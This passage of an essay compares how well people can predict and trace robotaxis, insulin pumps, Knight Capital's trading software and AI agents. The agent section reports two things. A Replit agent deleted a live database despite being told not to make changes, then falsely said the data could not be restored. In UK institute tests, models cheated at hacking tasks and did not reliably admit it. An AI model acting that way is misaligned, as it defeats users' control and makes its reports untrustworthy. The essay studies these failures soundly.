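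The city also cannot trace the stops as well as Waymo can. Waymo claims confidentiality for its detailed data on them, so city officials do not know where each stop happened or how long it lasted. They wanted this information to plan for the next emergency, and they would also need it to learn which streets or situations tend to produce stops. Waymo points out that its own data cannot always show whether a car needed the remote worker's help unless an expert reviews the stop.

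Neither side reports testing how well emergency crews can predict what the cars will do. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to interact with the cars. The training may well have helped crews move a stopped car, but it is not evidence that they could tell which cars would stop.

One stopped car usually does little harm, but a fleet running the same software can get stuck for the same reason at the same time. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, noted in a commentary that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear the jam, someone may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car separately. The harm also depends on where the cars stop. The first fire crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 pm, had to move a Waymo out of the way so that other crews could get through.

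### What the regulators changed

Waymo told the commission that the outage had raised no safety or reliability issue that required new rules. It had already set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need to send fewer requests. The city replied that earthquakes and widespread power cuts are certain to happen, and asked the state to require companies to test their emergency plans with local agencies.

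The city has the better argument. Waymo's changes address the cause of this failure, but an earthquake might lead hundreds of cars to send a different kind of request at once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that city supervisors at a March 2026 hearing also doubted that the company's promises were sufficient. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the two sides agreed that they relied too much on first responders to remove stopped cars.

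State rules have since become stricter. The regulations announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Local officials can close an area to driverless cars during an emergency, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. Companies must also report immobilised vehicles. Some of these rules took effect in April 2026, and the state is phasing in the rest.

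Another law takes effect in July 2028. According to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), companies will have to send a technician when emergency officials ask for one and report their response times every quarter. A company can be fined up to $10,000 if its car blocks an emergency vehicle for more than 30 minutes after such a request.

These rules mainly help people correct failures sooner. They do less to help people predict what the cars will do, but they also make prediction less important, because a fire crew that can have a street cleared does not need to know what each car would have done there.

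The department can also restrict where a fleet drives. In November 2026 it called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). Like dark signals, roadworks temporarily change what drivers are supposed to do at a place the car has driven through many times.

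Waymo's fix creates a smaller problem for prediction. The company says its cars will now cross dark traffic signals "more decisively", so anyone who learned in December that a Waymo may sit at one for several minutes now has to learn that it is more likely to go.

### An insulin pump that changes with an update

An update to a medical device can be dangerous if it invalidates what the user has learned. People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, and too much can make them lose consciousness or kill them. In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes, and software adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. Most of these systems are "hybrid", meaning the wearer still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

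The wearer of an automated insulin system is the main person who has to predict what it will do, along with parents or carers if the wearer is a child. They need to look several hours ahead, because insulin keeps working for hours and can't be removed, but they don't need to predict every small dose. Someone about to exercise or go to sleep needs to know roughly where their glucose is heading and when the software might stop adjusting the dose.

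The MiniMed 670G, which in 2016 became the first hybrid system approved in the United States, shows why the second point matters. Its software left automatic mode if it had delivered insulin at its maximum rate for four hours, or at its minimum rate for two and a half. This was sensible because a long spell at either limit may mean that the sensor is wrong or that insulin is not reaching the body. The system sounded an alert, so its feedback was stronger than the MD-88's. But a wearer who did not know the rule could be woken by the alarm and not understand why it had sounded.

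The way people use these systems also shows what they expect of them. Some wearers expect the software to bring down high glucose too slowly, so they enter carbohydrates they have not eaten, known as "phantom carbs", to make the pump deliver extra insulin. Diabetes clinics discourage this, but it depends on a fairly accurate mental model. The wearer has noticed how the system usually responds and found an input that changes the response, much as an operator might compensate for a pump that always delivers 10% too much.

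A software update can make this habit dangerous. The MiniMed 770G also lacked automatic correction doses, but in 2023 its manufacturer, Medtronic, offered owners an upgrade that added them. Suppose a wearer's glucose is 250 milligrams per decilitre, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 50. Before the upgrade, the wearer would enter 20 grams of phantom carbs, and the pump would deliver two units, bringing the glucose down to 150. After the upgrade, the pump has already delivered 1.5 units automatically when the wearer enters the same 20 grams. The total of 3.5 units would bring the glucose down to 75, just above the level of 70 that doctors usually count as too low. The wearer's understanding of the pump was right before the upgrade. The new software may be better for most people, but it puts this wearer at greater risk.

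The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed that upgrade in the ordinary way. For software that uses machine learning, it also lets manufacturers get approval for some changes in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan has three parts:

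- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results a change must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the risks will be kept under control

If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol. Any other significant change still needs a new application. For a hypothetical program that predicts glucose levels, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the program on data from more patients if its average error does not increase.

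Patients get improvements sooner, and the FDA still decides beforehand what may change and how the manufacturer must test it. However, a lower average error does not guarantee that the device is as predictable as before. The retrained program might be more accurate overall but respond differently after exercise, even if a particular wearer had learned to rely on it then. Bansal and colleagues found the same problem with updates to an AI that people worked with.

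The guidance recommends telling users that the device has such a plan and that updates may change how it performs. That is useful, but the wearer in the example needed a more specific warning, such as "the pump now corrects high glucose by itself, so do not enter food you have not eaten". A manufacturer could find out which warnings people need by asking experienced users to predict what the updated device will do in various situations and noting where they are wrong.

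The guidance also covers software that adapts separately to each patient. Two devices of the same model could then behave differently, so advice from another user or an online forum would be less reliable.

Wearers can usually trace back what the system did, because an app shows their glucose, the doses and the mode. They can less often see how the software calculated a dose. Loop, an open-source app, also shows the glucose forecast it bases doses on, which lets wearers trace forward to some extent. If the forecast doesn't account for a meal they have just eaten, they can see that they forgot to enter it.

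It is harder to say how often these devices surprise people. Clinical trials usually report how much of the time people's glucose stays within a healthy range, which measures how well the treatment works but not whether anyone could predict the device's behavior. US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. They do not have to report a dose that only puzzled the wearer, even if it reveals a misunderstanding that could matter later.

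### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

People who wear insulin pumps have no access to most of the software they depend on. Knight Capital, a broker, owned the trading software that failed on 1 August 2012, but its staff still did not foresee what it would do. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, describes the failure in detail. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

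Knight used a program called SMARS to send customers' orders to stock exchanges. It received each "parent" order and, where necessary, split it into smaller "child" orders. The failure developed over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
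3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. In late July a technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. Nobody checked.
5. On 1 August, orders with the flag set to "yes" reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter.

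SMARS made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million closing these positions.

SMARS followed rules that people had written, so it was an automated system in Scharre's sense, and someone who knew all five facts could easily have predicted the failure. But the facts dated from different years, and whoever copied the code in 2012 may never have heard of the counter that Knight moved in 2005. SMARS was traceable in principle, but that helped little because nobody had put the facts together.

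The system had also produced a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal program sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had abandoned the Power Peg function nine years earlier, so the message should have surprised anyone who read it and recognised the name. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

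Once trading started, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it correctly. The guess was understandable, since the trouble had started on that code's first day, but removing the new code left the old code in place, so Power Peg started on those servers too. It was nearly impossible for staff to trace the failure while the firm was losing $10 million a minute, though investigators with plenty of time later did so easily.

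Knight's staff needed to be sure that SMARS would never send orders for more shares than customers had asked for, but they did not need to predict individual trades. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the program when it behaved strangely. The account that filled up had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The screen that staff used for monitoring did not display the limits.

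If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they increased by about $2.5 million a second. An automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered within the first second, faster than any human overseer could have reacted. US rules already required brokers to have automatic controls of this kind. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls, but they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

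Knight had missed an earlier chance to learn from a surprise. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data when the market opened and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist but, according to the SEC, did not consider more broadly whether it could prevent erroneous orders from any of its systems.

Knight's trading affected traders outside the firm. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of all trading, and the price moved by more than 10%. Someone selling one of these shares that morning might have got a much better or worse price than expected, with no way of knowing why.

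### AI agents and their users

Unlike traders and pump manufacturers, users of AI agents often cannot write down in advance what their software should do. An agent is a language model that can take actions such as running commands, changing files or sending emails. Users give it a goal so that they don't have to specify the steps, so they mainly need to predict which limits it will stay within.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

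Lemkin had tried to make the agent predictable as many users would, by telling it what not to do. His expectation was clear and reasonable, but wrong. He discovered the deletion from the agent's messages, one of which attributed it to having "panicked". This explanation sounds plausible but is not evidence of what caused the deletion, just as the language model's description of carrying the 1 was not evidence of how it added two numbers. The incorrect message about restoring the data could have done more harm, because a user who believed it might have given up on recovering the data.

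Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones. Like an automatic trading limit, this remedy doesn't depend on predicting what the system will try to do, because an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it.

One incident does not show how common such behaviour is. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured a related behaviour, cheating, in tests where agents had to find a hidden piece of text by hacking without breaking certain rules. Every model it tested tried to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute ran each model 475 times. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The difference between the two GPT models could be due to chance. The rates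 come from hacking tests, so they do not show how often the same models would cheat in ordinary work.

A low rate of cheating makes an agent easier to predict overall but makes each case of cheating more surprising. Suppose one agent cheats in 1% of runs and another in 50%. A user who knows these rates can predict the first agent much better, but a case of cheating has a surprisal of 6.6 bits for the first agent, compared with 1 bit for the second.

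When the institute asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said it was allowed, and the institute thinks they may have genuinely misunderstood the rules. Either way, users cannot reliably find out whether an agent kept to the rules by asking it.

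### Longer tasks, longer logs

Agents also work on much longer tasks than they used to. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes on half of its attempts. In March 2025, METR estimated that the best model had a time horizon of about an hour on its mostly software-based tasks, and found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

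The time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, and an agent may finish much sooner. For the user, the number of decisions the agent makes matters more than the elapsed time. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions for each hour of a person's work, and the user would object to one action in a thousand. In a one-hour task, the chance of at least one objectionable action is about 2%. In a 30-hour task with 600 actions, it is about 45% (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰). Each action is as predictable in the longer task as in the shorter one, but the user has to foresee 30 times as many. This calculation assumes that the actions are independent. In practice, an early misunderstanding may affect everything that follows, so objectionable actions would tend to be concentrated in fewer tasks.

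An agent's activity log can help the user trace what happened. It typically lists the commands the agent ran, the files it changed and the websites it opened, often with the model's written reasoning or a summary. The commands and changes are evidence of what the agent did. The written reasoning is weaker evidence of why, and a summary by the same agent is weaker still, given how the institute's models described their own cheating.

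Even an accurate log is less useful when it is long. If a user needs ten seconds to check each of 600 actions, reading the log takes an hour and forty minutes. Many users will presumably read the summary instead. A better display might start with the irreversible actions, such as deletions, payments and emails, because the user has the least time to correct those. Better still, the agent could ask before taking them, as long as it asks rarely enough for the user to read each request properly. Waymo's queue of confirmations shows the risk of sending too many requests to too few people.

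There is little evidence about how well users can predict what agents will do during such tasks. The experiments by Vafa and colleagues and by Hong and Roth, for example, asked people to predict single answers to questions. Someone who can guess whether a model will get a sum right may have no idea whether it will delete a file to finish a job. Researchers could test users' predictions by showing them a task and a list of possible actions, asking which ones the agent would take without permission, and comparing their answers with what the agent does over many runs.

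### The four systems compared

| Question | Robotaxis | Insulin pumps | Trading software (Knight) | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to predict it? | Passengers, other road users, emergency crews | Wearers and carers | The firm's staff | The user who sets the task |
| In what detail, how far ahead? | The next move, and whether the car will clear the road within minutes | The course of glucose and any change of mode, over several hours | That orders sent never exceed orders received, throughout the trading day | Which limits it will respect, over hundreds of actions |
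| How well do they, when tested? | Neither Waymo nor the city reports a test | Trials usually measure glucose instead | Reviews did not consider a fault in the program itself | Tested mostly on single answers |
| Who can trace its actions? | The company, afterwards; the city lacks the detailed data | Wearers can see doses and modes, but less often the calculation | Investigators, afterwards; staff guessed wrong at the time | Users can see actions in the log, but not reliably the causes |
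| How often does it surprise people, and who records it? | 42 reported incidents in one evening, against 1,593 long stops | Unknown; official reports cover injuries and serious malfunctions | A $7.5 million loss ten months earlier led only to a narrow repair | UK testers found cheating in up to 14.1% of a model's runs; ordinary surprises are mostly uncounted |
| How much harm before correction? | An ambulance delayed by 40 minutes, and more if many cars stop together | Insulin already delivered keeps working for hours | Over $460 million from 45 minutes of trading | Whatever its access allows; a deletion takes effect at once |
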